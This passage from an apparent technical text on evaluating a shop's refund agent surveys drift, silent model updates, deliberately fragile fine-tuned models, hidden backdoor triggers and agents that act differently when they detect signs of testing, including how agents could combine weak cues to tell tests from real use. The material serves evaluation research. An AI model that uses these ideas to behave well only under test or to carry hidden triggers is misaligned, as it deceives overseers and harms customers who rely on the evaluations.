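All the methods so far assume that the agent stays the same while the evaluators collect data and while customers use it. The shop wants its guarantee to last three months, and four things could change in that time.

The provider may replace the language model, and the agent's behaviour may then change overnight for every kind of customer. The shop may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the shop's own examples. An agent with a memory can change a little after each conversation, even if nobody changes the model. The customers may also change, as in the courier strike example, where the violation rate rose although the agent stayed the same.

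A change in customers is the easiest of these to handle. The shop can count how common each kind of request is now and recalculate the violation rate, as long as the evaluators measured a rate for each kind and the agent still treats each kind the same way. After any of the other changes, the old test conversations come from a different agent. Evaluators can test an agent with a copy of its current memory, but the results describe the agent with that memory and may not hold next month.

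### Silent changes to deployed models

Providers often change models without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

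That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at a constant rate, a model has about a 19% chance of changing during the three months the shop's guarantee is meant to cover.

One test for changes in a language model sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request alongside other people's. The test therefore averages them over two periods and measures the difference, then shuffles the replies between the periods many times. If shuffling rarely produces as large a difference, noise is an unlikely explanation. On models that the researchers had altered themselves, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the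 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the reply itself. It searches for prompts on which a model's two most probable first tokens are tied. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which the model always returns the same token. Three replies to a tied prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the researchers combined up to five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found changes at eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. A public changelog confirmed that at one of the eight, Together AI had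 redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

Sometimes even the provider doesn't know that its system has changed. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Developers can also look for changes in ordinary output. *You've Changed* (2025) compares text collected at different times using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can detect the effects of subtle prompt injection (instructions slipped into the model's input).

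An alarm from any of these tests is a reason to evaluate the agent again, but it doesn't show whether the agent now breaks the approval rule, since the change may be harmless. A model's reply to "x" also gives no information about new customers or what the agent has stored in its memory.

### Convergence to a moving target

Most of the senses of convergence described earlier require a target that doesn't change. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, point out that a learner may see only one example before the target changes, so we shouldn't expect its guesses to converge. They instead require the learner to track the target, which means that from some point on, its chance of a mistake on each new example must stay below ε.

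A simple case shows what tracking costs. Suppose the evaluators want to know how often the agent currently asks for approval when it should, and they average its last n answers. If the answers are independent and the true rate is p, the sampling error (one standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n). But the answers are about n/2 queries old on average. If the true rate drifts steadily by γ per query, the estimate lags behind it by about γn/2. The combined error is at most about

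1/(2√n) + γn/2.

More answers reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the error that remains:

n = (2γ)^(−2/3), error = ¾ (2γ)^(1/3).

For γ = 10^−6, a drift of one percentage point per 10,000 queries, the errors in percentage points are:

| Answers averaged (n) | Sampling error | Lag | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
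| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 6,300 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 20,000 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Even with a million recorded answers, evaluators would get the most accurate estimate by averaging only the last 6,300. Their error would stay near 0.9 percentage points however much data they collected, and it would halve only if the drift were eight times slower.

Sampling error is smaller for rare events. For a violation rate near 0.1%, the best window is about 1,000 conversations and the combined error is about 0.15 percentage points, which is still larger than the violation rate itself.

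### Learning under bounded drift

Helmbold and Long prove a similar limit for learning a whole rule, such as one that predicts which conversations end in a violation. In their setting the inputs come from a fixed distribution while the true rule changes, and consecutive rules disagree on at most a share Δ of inputs. The learner discards old examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recent ones. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The learner's chance of error stays below ε if Δ is at most a constant times

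ε² / (d ln(1/ε)).

For two common classes of rules, they also prove that no algorithm can tolerate a drift faster than a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. Some limit on the drift is essential, because if an adversary could switch at random between "every conversation is a violation" and "none is", no learner could expect to be right more than half the time. Their adversary must choose the whole sequence of rules before the learner sees any examples, so the theorem does not cover an agent that changes in response to the evaluators' queries.

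*Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) covers the opposite case, in which the rule is fixed and the inputs drift, as when a shop's customers change. As the number of examples t grows, the error bound at first falls in proportion to d/t, then levels off at around d^(2/3) U^(1/2), where U is the most that the probability of any set of inputs may change at each step. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* describes an algorithm for the case where both the rule and the inputs drift. Its long-run error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

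Helmbold and Long assume that the current rule labels every current example correctly, which is unrealistic for a language model whose responses vary. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) drops that assumption and measures error relative to the best rule in the class. The tolerable drift then falls to around ε³/d, the same cube-root relationship as in the averaging example.

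To use these results, evaluators must know a limit on the drift in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, call that requirement unrealistic and show how to choose a window without it. Their algorithm compares the last r examples with the last 2r, doubling r until the two samples differ by more than sampling error could explain. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the drift. But the formula for that error contains the drift, which is often impossible to estimate when each distribution supplies only one example. The shop's evaluators could therefore choose a good window and still be unable to say how wrong their estimate might be.

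### Prediction intervals under drift

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around the output of any predictive model, without assuming anything about how the model works. Suppose the evaluators have a program that predicts how much the agent will refund, and they want a range that contains the true amount 90% of the time. They check the program against 999 past conversations. If the 900th smallest error is $12, the range is the prediction plus or minus $12.

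This works if the conversations are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. The next conversation's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest.

Drift breaks exchangeability, and Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much coverage it can cost. They give each past conversation i a weight w_i between 0 and 1. Write Z for the whole sequence, including the new conversation, and Z^i for the same sequence with the new conversation and conversation i swapped. Then

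loss of coverage ≤ Σ w_i d(Z, Z^i) / (1 + Σ w_i),

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the conversations are independent, d(Z, Z^i) is at most twice the distance between the distribution of conversation i and that of the new one.

Suppose that distance grows by at most 10^−5 with each conversation. With equal weights and the 999 conversations, this drift lowers coverage by at most one percentage point, leaving at least 89%. With a record of 9,999 conversations, the loss could reach ten points. If the evaluators instead multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time, the loss is at most 0.2 points however long the record is. But the margin is then less precise, because only the last hundred or so conversations have much weight. Barber and colleagues found that, on Australian electricity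 data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target over a long stretch, while that of their weighted version stayed close to it.

The formula holds for any kind of drift, but the evaluators don't know the distances in it. They also have to fix the weights before seeing the data. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum is small. If the provider replaces the model just before the new conversation, every past conversation may be far from it, and the formula may guarantee no coverage.

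### What one harmless update can do

The drift bounds assume that a small change to a system has a small effect on its behaviour. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that black-box tests cannot establish this for a model that someone will later train further. The paper defines a model as aligned if it never gives any of a specified set of forbidden answers, and as robust if it stays aligned after one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, on a given set of examples. Under these definitions, no black-box evaluation can certify that a model is robust, even with unlimited queries and even if the training examples are unrelated to the forbidden answers.

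The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two numbers. In one version both numbers are 1, and in another they are 10 and 0.1. Both versions return every input unchanged, so no query distinguishes them. If each version is then trained for one step of size 0.1, using half the squared error, on an example with input 1 and correct output 2, the step changes each number in proportion to the other. In the first version both numbers become 1.1, and the output for an input of 1 rises to 1.21. In the second they become 10.01 and 1.1, and the output rises to about 11.

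Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They write a network's last layer as the product W₂W₁ and replace it with (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁), which computes the same function for any invertible matrix A. They show how to choose A so that one training step makes the network produce a forbidden answer. The formal proof assumes that training uses squared error and updates only these two matrices. It also needs some technical conditions, such as that the network makes at least one error on the training examples, since otherwise the step would change nothing. The number of forbidden answers that one step can make the network produce grows in proportion to the number of hidden units.

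The experiments used two language models deliberately trained to behave well at first and badly after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B. The private facts, which the model is supposed to have forgotten, concern invented authors.

| | Ordinary model, before | Ordinary model, after | Fragile model, before | Fragile model, after |
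|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Score on private facts (lower is better) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The fragile version of the second model, Mistral-7B, similarly went from 94.8% safe replies to 4.4%. The trigger did not work with every update. After a step on school mathematics problems, the fragile Llama still gave 92.3% safe replies and revealed no private facts. The researchers tried and failed to build a trigger for steps a tenth as large.

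The ordinary models barely changed, and Bakman and colleagues do not claim that normal training produces models as fragile as those in their experiments. They do suggest that milder fragility may arise naturally, and they cite earlier work in which overfitting a model on just ten harmless examples made it answer harmful requests. Unlike the models in the theorem, the fragile models in the experiments did not behave exactly like the originals, so more thorough testing might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model could also train it to pass any fixed benchmark.

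For the shop, this means 3,000 clean conversations before fine-tuning support no guarantee about the agent afterwards, unless the evaluators can also examine the weights or justify an assumption about the training. They can still test the updated agent before releasing it. This works well for occasional updates, but an agent whose weights change continually has no final version to test.

### Contradictory observations

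Change is also a problem for L*, which treats every answer as permanent. The agent might refuse an unapproved refund on Monday and grant the same request on Thursday. Practitioners usually repeat each query and take the majority answer, but if that answer is wrong, the learner has to rebuild its model from scratch.

*Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) describes software that stores observations separately from the learner. When a new answer contradicts an old one, the software removes only the conflicting observations and restarts the learner, which can reuse the rest without repeating those tests. It settles conflicts by keeping either the most recent answer, which suits a system that has changed, or the most frequent one, which suits random noise.

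The framework was tested on 36 machines drawn from real systems, with 4 to 66 states each and random errors added to the inputs or outputs. It recovered the correct machine in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for standard methods. It has not yet been evaluated on systems that change during learning, and it excludes changes made by an adversary.

If a system changes once and then stays fixed, a model built from the most recent answers should eventually match the new version. Until then, the model may mix old and new behaviour, because an old answer remains until a new test contradicts it. If the system keeps changing, the model may never match any single version of it.

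Either rule can also discard the evidence that matters most for safety. If the agent pays without approval in 1% of identical conversations, the most frequent answer is "no payment", and the most recent answer will usually be the same. The learned machine would then show no violation, even though the evaluators had seen one. Evaluators should therefore keep a separate record of violations.

### Monitoring in use

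Since tests before launch cannot rule out later change, the shop could keep checking the agent while it works. Barber and colleagues mention methods that test for exchangeability as observations arrive and can be used to find when a system changed. For log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM, a method from 1954 that adds up small signs of change and raises an alarm when the total is large enough.

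For the refund agent, a CUSUM score could rise by 1 with each unapproved payment and fall by 0.004 with each conversation, but never below zero. An alarm would go off when the score reached 3. If the agent normally made unapproved payments in 0.1% of conversations, the score would usually stay near zero, and the shop would get a false alarm about once every 350,000 conversations. If that rate jumped to 1%, the alarm would go off after about 500 conversations on average, by which time the agent would have made about five unapproved payments. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

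A monitor that counts violations can raise a true alarm only after the first violation. This may be acceptable for refunds of a few hundred dollars, but the monitor cannot protect the shop from an event that must not happen even once. Anyone who relies on monitoring in a safety case therefore has to state how much harm could occur before the alarm.

Tests of the underlying model can sometimes give a warning before any violation because they detect the change itself, but they still need data from after the change. The 2025 log-probability test compares adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples, so a full day passes before the later window contains only replies from the new model. A shop with two million conversations a year handles about 5,500 a day. If the new model broke the rule in 1% of them, it would make about 55 unapproved payments that day. The shop can avoid this delay for its own updates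 by testing each version before customers use it, but it can do this for the provider's changes only if the provider announces them in advance.

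## Behaviour that depends on rare or hidden contexts

An unchanged system can do much worse in use than in testing if the situations it handles badly were rare in the tests. This can happen without any deception, as it does with driverless cars. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes cars that cope with rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but says the company was still working on snow. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that Waymo and Tesla were bringing robotaxis to Detroit after operating largely in warmer places. That same month, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

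The refund agent in the earlier courier-strike example had a weakness of this kind. For another example, suppose the agent treats a refund to a gift card as store credit and never asks for approval, even above $200. Only one test conversation in 10,000 involves a large gift-card refund. After launch, the shop promotes gift cards heavily, and such refunds come up in one conversation in ten.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Vishal Srivastava calls the inputs that set off such behaviour the trigger set. In this section, ε is the probability of a trigger input in testing, and δ is the probability of one in deployment. They no longer stand for the error and confidence of a PAC guarantee. Here ε is 0.0001 and δ is 0.1. The loss gap L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an unapproved payment counts as a harm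 of 1, and the agent makes one on every trigger input and never otherwise, then L = 1 and the risk in deployment is δL, or 10%.

### A limit on random testing

Srivastava uses the two-point method, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, to prove how badly random tests can mislead an evaluator. It takes two systems that produce similar evidence but have different risks, and shows that no single estimate of risk can be accurate for both. In the shop example, the two systems are the agent with the gift-card weakness and a careful agent that always asks for approval. They respond identically outside the trigger set.

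1. Each random test misses the trigger set with probability 1 − ε, so all m tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. The two agents then produce the same evidence.
2. The evaluators must report a single figure for the risk. The true figure is 0 for the careful agent and δL for the other. If they report less than half of δL, they are wrong by more than δL/2 about the weak agent. If they report more, they are wrong by more than δL/2 about the careful one.
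3. If the two agents are equally likely, evaluators with identical evidence end up on the wrong side half the time.

For at least one of the agents, the expected error is therefore at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The true minimum error is twice the bound in the proof. If the evaluators report r, their errors about the two agents are at least r and δL − r, which average δL/2. The proof counts only the cases where the report falls on the wrong side. The table uses Srivastava's figure with ε = 0.0001.

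| Random tests (m) | Chance that no test hits a trigger | Minimum expected error | If δL = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.23 δL | 2.3 points |
| 3,000 | 74% | 0.19 δL | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.092 δL | 0.9 points |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.012 δL | 0.1 points |

If the trigger were some sign that a conversation is real, ε would be 0 and δ would be 1, and the minimum would stay at L/4 no matter how many tests the evaluators ran.

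The theorem assumes that evaluators know both candidate agents and how common triggers will be in use, but the shop's evaluators don't. After 100,000 random tests they would probably have seen about ten gift-card violations, but they would still report a rate of 0.01% unless someone told them about the promotion. The context may also be hidden from them. If their log records messages and payments but not how customers originally paid, they could see all ten violations and not know what the cases had in common.

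The theorem is pessimistic in another respect, because it concerns the worst case. Srivastava says it does not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. It also covers only random tests, whereas an evaluator who thought of gift cards could find the weakness in a single conversation.

### Evaluators who choose their questions

Srivastava proves a limit for evaluators who can ask anything and choose each question in light of the earlier answers. The proof requires triggers that no reasoning would find, so he uses a hash function, which assigns every possible input a number that looks random. An input is a trigger if its number falls in the lowest fraction ε of the range. Any new question has probability ε of being a trigger, so m questions find one with probability at most mε.

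But triggers scattered in this way are rare for real customers too. On average they make up only a share ε of any population of inputs chosen without knowledge of the hash function. The difference in risk between the safe and the unsafe agent shrinks from δL to εL, and the minimum expected error becomes

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

After 1,000 questions, this is about 0.002 percentage points, a thousandth of the limit for random testing. The theorem therefore allows a clever evaluator to do far better than a random one when the triggers have a pattern, as snow and gift cards do.

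The difference in risk can be large only if real inputs keep containing triggers that evaluators cannot find. Srivastava constructs such a case by assuming that trapdoor one-way functions exist. Anyone with the formula can compute such a function, but only someone with a secret key can feasibly reverse it. For example, a refund agent might misbehave only if a message contains a code that the function turns into the customer's order number. Someone with the key could add the right code to every real message, making δ equal to 1, while a tester guessing codes would practically never find one. The tester must also be unable to compute the function, since otherwise they could pick any code and work out which order number it matches.

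Cryptographers rely on such functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A long secret password would defeat a limited number of guesses without that assumption, for the same reason as the combination lock described earlier. In either case, somebody has to build the trigger on purpose and supply it in deployment. More generally, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no feasible black-box test will detect, and that for some kinds of model even full access to the weights does not help.

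### Probing the internals

Srivastava argues that evaluators could get around these limits with a probe, a program that reads a model's internals and reports whether an input has triggered it. The probe's quality γ is the share of trigger inputs it flags plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves unflagged, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one has γ = 0. To estimate the deployment risk to within ε_R, with a probability of failure of at most η, he calculates that it is enough to have

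(18 / (γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from testing. With γ = 0.5 and ε_R = η = 0.05, that is about 158,000 of each.

Evaluators who can sample real conversations and check the payment log do not need a probe. A standard result that the paper itself uses, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the same guarantee from

ln(2/η) / (2ε_R²) ≈ 738

real conversations. The black-box evaluators in the earlier theorems had no deployment samples at all, so the advantage in this comparison does not come from internal access alone. The formula also presumes that evaluators know the probe's quality. To measure it, they would normally need examples of trigger inputs, which they are still looking for.

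Srivastava's proof also adjusts the estimated harm for the probe's errors with a formula that is generally wrong unless the probe is perfect. For the agent with the gift-card weakness and a probe that correctly classifies 75% of trigger inputs and 75% of other inputs (γ = 0.5), the formula gives an average harm on trigger inputs of about 0.04% when applied to the test conversations. The true figure is 100%. The estimated risk in deployment is then close to zero instead of 10%, however much data the evaluators collect. The proof also treats all 158,000 test conversations as evidence about harm on trigger inputs, although only about 16 of them would contain a trigger.

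I still expect a good probe to be useful where harm does not appear in logs, because evaluators could not score real conversations directly in those cases. But this theorem does not show how many samples they would need.

### Carrying a behavioural model over to new inputs

Learning theorists have also proved that some guarantees can hold when inputs change. These results apply to a behavioural model, such as a rule that predicts which conversations will end in an unapproved payment. Evaluators need labelled test conversations and a sample of real customers' inputs, but they don't need the agent's responses to those inputs. The shop might get this sample before launch from old messages to its human staff, though customers may write differently to an agent.

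Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied domain adaptation, which means using a rule learned in one setting in another. Leaving out sampling error, they prove that for every rule h in a class,

err_use(h) ≤ err_test(h) + D + λ.

Two rules in the class may disagree at different rates in testing and in use. D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules. λ is the smallest total error, in testing plus in use, that a single rule in the class can achieve.

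Suppose the class contains only two rules, "the agent never makes an unapproved payment" and "it makes one on every large gift-card refund". They disagree on 0.01% of test conversations and 10% of real ones, so D is 9.99 percentage points. One of the rules is exactly right, so λ is zero. If no test involved a gift card, the evaluators can't tell which rule is right, but they can still conclude that the first is wrong about at most roughly 10% of real conversations. If the agent does make these payments, the first rule's true error is 10%.

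Evaluators can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to distinguish test inputs from real ones, as Ben-David and colleagues show. Finding the best classifier is usually intractable, so they approximate it. Their general allowance for sampling error adds about 34 percentage points with 3,000 inputs of each kind, even for this class of two rules. Counting gift cards in both samples would be much more precise in such a simple case.

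The evaluators can't estimate λ from unlabelled inputs, because it depends on what the agent does with real customers. If the agent responded to the same message differently in tests and in use, no single rule would fit both and λ would be large, but the evaluators couldn't tell this from the customers' messages alone.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A predictor can also decline to predict. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm called Rejectron that first picks a rule that fits all the labelled examples. It then looks for another rule that also fits them but disagrees with the first on many real inputs. It declines to predict wherever the two rules disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules.

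If no test conversation involved a gift card, both of the shop's rules fit the data, but they give different predictions for a tenth of real conversations. Rejectron would therefore make no prediction about large gift-card refunds, and the shop could send those to its staff.

The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of real inputs. For a class of VC dimension d, with n labelled test inputs and n unlabelled real ones, let

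r = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/η)/n.

With probability at least 1 − η, the algorithm is wrong on at most a fraction 2r of real inputs and abstains on at most a fraction r of test inputs. With d = 10, η = 0.05 and a million inputs of each kind, r is about 3.4%, so the algorithm could be wrong on up to 6.8% of real inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the combined rate of errors and abstentions cannot, in general, fall faster than √(d/n). Halving that rate therefore takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much in ordinary PAC learning.

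There is no absolute limit on how often the algorithm can abstain in use. If real customers have nothing in common with test customers, it may abstain on all of them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture that included capitals. A variant of Rejectron achieved high accuracy and rejected mostly the capitals. The researchers warn that uneven rejections can be harmful. For example, customers with gift cards might always have to wait for a human.

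The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows the chosen rule picks the real inputs. So customers may send any inputs, but the agent must follow the same rule in tests and in use, and the class must contain that rule. If the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time in both settings, it may be impossible to get the combined rate of errors and abstentions below something on the order of 10%.

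*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends this approach to systems that act over many steps. The learner imitates an expert, using full demonstrations from one environment and recordings from a new one that show the situations the expert met but not the expert's actions. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit would act differently. When the policies are deterministic and the total loss over a run is bounded, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the run. If each step were treated as a separate decision, the number needed would grow with the square of the length.

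Their example is a car trained on dry, sunny roads that pulls over in a blizzard. But their performance measure counts only losses before the car stops, so it assigns no penalty to stopping. Robotaxis in San Francisco caused traffic jams when they could not continue. Stopping is less disruptive for the refund agent, since a member of staff can take over the conversation.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole population

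In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) give the learner the coarser choice of accepting or rejecting the whole new population of inputs. If it accepts, it must supply a rule that, with high probability, has low error on that population. It must also usually accept if the new inputs have the same distribution as the test inputs, which rules out a learner that always rejects.

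One of their methods finds the region where rules disagree despite fitting the test data well, and accepts only if few real inputs fall in it. It would reject with a tenth of the shop's real conversations in the gift-card region. Another method compares the two samples' averages of the input features and of products of those features. Either method gives the evaluators a guarantee for the whole population or a warning that they have none, but a rejection does not itself identify which customers the shop should send to staff.

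The method assumes nothing about the distribution of real inputs, but its efficient algorithms need test inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. These algorithms work for simple classes such as halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted features and predict a violation if the total passes a threshold. For some other classes, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs time exponential in the number of features, although ordinary PAC learning is much faster. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model.

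*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assumption of a convenient test distribution matters. Without assumptions about that distribution, any efficient learner that accepts or rejects whole populations can be converted into an efficient one that abstains on individual inputs. Computer scientists already believed that efficient learning with individual abstentions was infeasible even for halfspaces. If they are right, efficiently learning halfspaces by accepting or rejecting whole populations is infeasible too.

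The difficulty disappears for halfspaces if the learner can choose its own questions before seeing the new inputs. Each answer helps it locate the threshold, and it can then predict confidently for inputs well away from that threshold. The shop's evaluators can question the agent this way, but they would also need to know that its violations follow a rule this simple. Choosing the questions does not help to find Srivastava's hashed triggers, because they follow no such rule.

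## Systems that can tell a test from real use

Evaluators can add gift-card refunds to their tests once they think of them, but they will find it much harder to stage a conversation with no sign of being a test. Any staged conversation may contain such a sign, such as a simulated payment system or a suspiciously tidy order history. An agent that responds to these signs could behave differently with every customer than it did with every evaluator.

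Evaluation awareness here means that a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Many researchers use the term more loosely, for a model that recognises a test or mentions one. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave as it would have anyway, and test results mislead only if the behaviour changes.

### The non-identifiability theorem

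Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that test behaviour may not reveal which of several systems an evaluator has. Write h for the conversation so far, z for any other information available to the agent that correlates with being tested, and π(a | h, z) for the probability that it then takes action a. The theorem has three premises:

1. The evaluators observe the agent in only a finite set of possible conversations.
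2. The agent's actions may depend on z.
3. Two possible agents act alike in every conversation in that set, but differently in some conversation outside it.

Therefore, no test confined to those conversations can distinguish the two agents. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the agent's actions, averaged over the cues that occur in tests. For example, if half of all test customers ask for $350 back, and either agent then asks for approval 90% of the time, both agents produce that exchange with probability 0.45. Every other test transcript is also equally likely with either agent, so the two belong to one indistinguishability class.

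An obvious objection is that the third premise nearly contains the conclusion. If two agents act alike in tests, it follows immediately that tests can't distinguish them. This argument doesn't need the second premise, since it also applies to the agent described earlier that breaks the rule only when a customer mentions a lawyer.

The theorem is therefore interesting only if such pairs exist among the systems people build. The second premise matters because it allows for agents that even tests with real customers' messages would not expose. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative and does not present it as a universal impossibility result.

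### A model built to fit the premises

To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to output a cautious label when its standing instructions included a notice that it was being evaluated, and a different label otherwise. On prompts it had not seen in training, the model chose the intended label every time. An evaluator who always included the notice could not have distinguished this model from one that always outputs the cautious label.

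He then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The model chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%), and in two-thirds of cases it produced no valid label. Of the 960 valid labels, 959 were the cautious one, whether the instructions described a test or real use. The model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognise tests in general. An evaluator who reworded the announcement would have noticed the model behaving oddly.

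Santos-Grueiro also uses this model to answer the objection that training favours simple behaviour and so would rarely produce a test-dependent system. About 1,500 examples were enough to produce one. But those examples explicitly rewarded the dependence, so the result shows only that ordinary training methods can create it. Showing that they tend to create it would require evidence from models that nobody trained to be test-dependent.

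### More tests of the same kind

Evaluators can usually reduce the risk of missing a rare fault by sampling more, but more sampling will not reveal a fault that occurs only when there are no signs of a test. The shop's bound of about 0.1% on violations therefore applies only to conversations with signs of a test.

A prior belief doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an evaluator starts out 95% sure that the agent never breaks the rule, and gives a 4% chance to a careless agent that breaks it in one conversation in 100 everywhere and a 1% chance to an agent that breaks it only when it sees no signs of a test. After 3,000 clean test conversations, the evaluator can practically rule out the careless agent. The probability of the test-sensitive agent rises from 1% to 1.04%, and three million more clean test conversations would not raise it noticeably further.

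Santos-Grueiro simulated a similar case, in which agents cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. In tests, the bridge always has guardrails. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut if it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, where half of the layouts had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

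*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that evaluations may still be informative under these conditions, but that people should base narrower claims on them. For the shop, the narrower claim would cover only conversations that look like the tests to the agent. To claim more, the evaluators need either a different kind of evidence, such as the payment log from real use, or a limit on how well the agent can recognise a test.

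### The leakage bound

Santos-Grueiro shows how much such a limit would help. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test or in use. This quantity measures how much the observations reduce uncertainty about which of the two it is in. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has an uncertainty of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

The agent's action can depend on the setting only through what the agent observes, so the action carries at most I nats of information about the setting. If tests and real use are equally likely, the information in the action equals a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's behaviour in the two settings. That divergence is at least V²/2, where V is the total variation distance between the two, the same measure as in the conformal prediction bound. Therefore

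V ≤ √(2I).

Suppose the agent's only cue is right 80% of the time, both in tests and in use. Then

I = ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.193 nats,

and the bound is √0.385 ≈ 0.62. The exact maximum is 0.6, which the agent reaches by misbehaving whenever the cue indicates real use. It then misbehaves in 80% of real conversations and 20% of tests.

| Accuracy of the cue | I (nats) | Bound on V | Exact maximum |
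|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

Above about 95% accuracy the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits anything.

The agent that reaches the maximum with the 80% cue would fail testing because it would make about 600 unapproved payments in 3,000 test conversations. With this cue, an agent's violation rate in real use can be at most four times its rate in tests (80% divided by 20%), so the shop's clean record would still support a bound of about 0.4% on the violation rate in real conversations.

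A different cue with the same average accuracy is far more dangerous. Suppose 60% of real conversations contain some sign that never occurs in tests. An agent that assumes it is being tested unless it sees the sign is right in every test and in 60% of real conversations, an average of 80%. It could misbehave whenever it sees the sign, and no test would ever show the misbehaviour. The shop should therefore worry most about signs of real use that its tests never contain.

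An agent can also combine weak cues. If it has five independent cues, each right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time. So I has to include everything the agent has seen by the time it acts.

### How well models recognise tests

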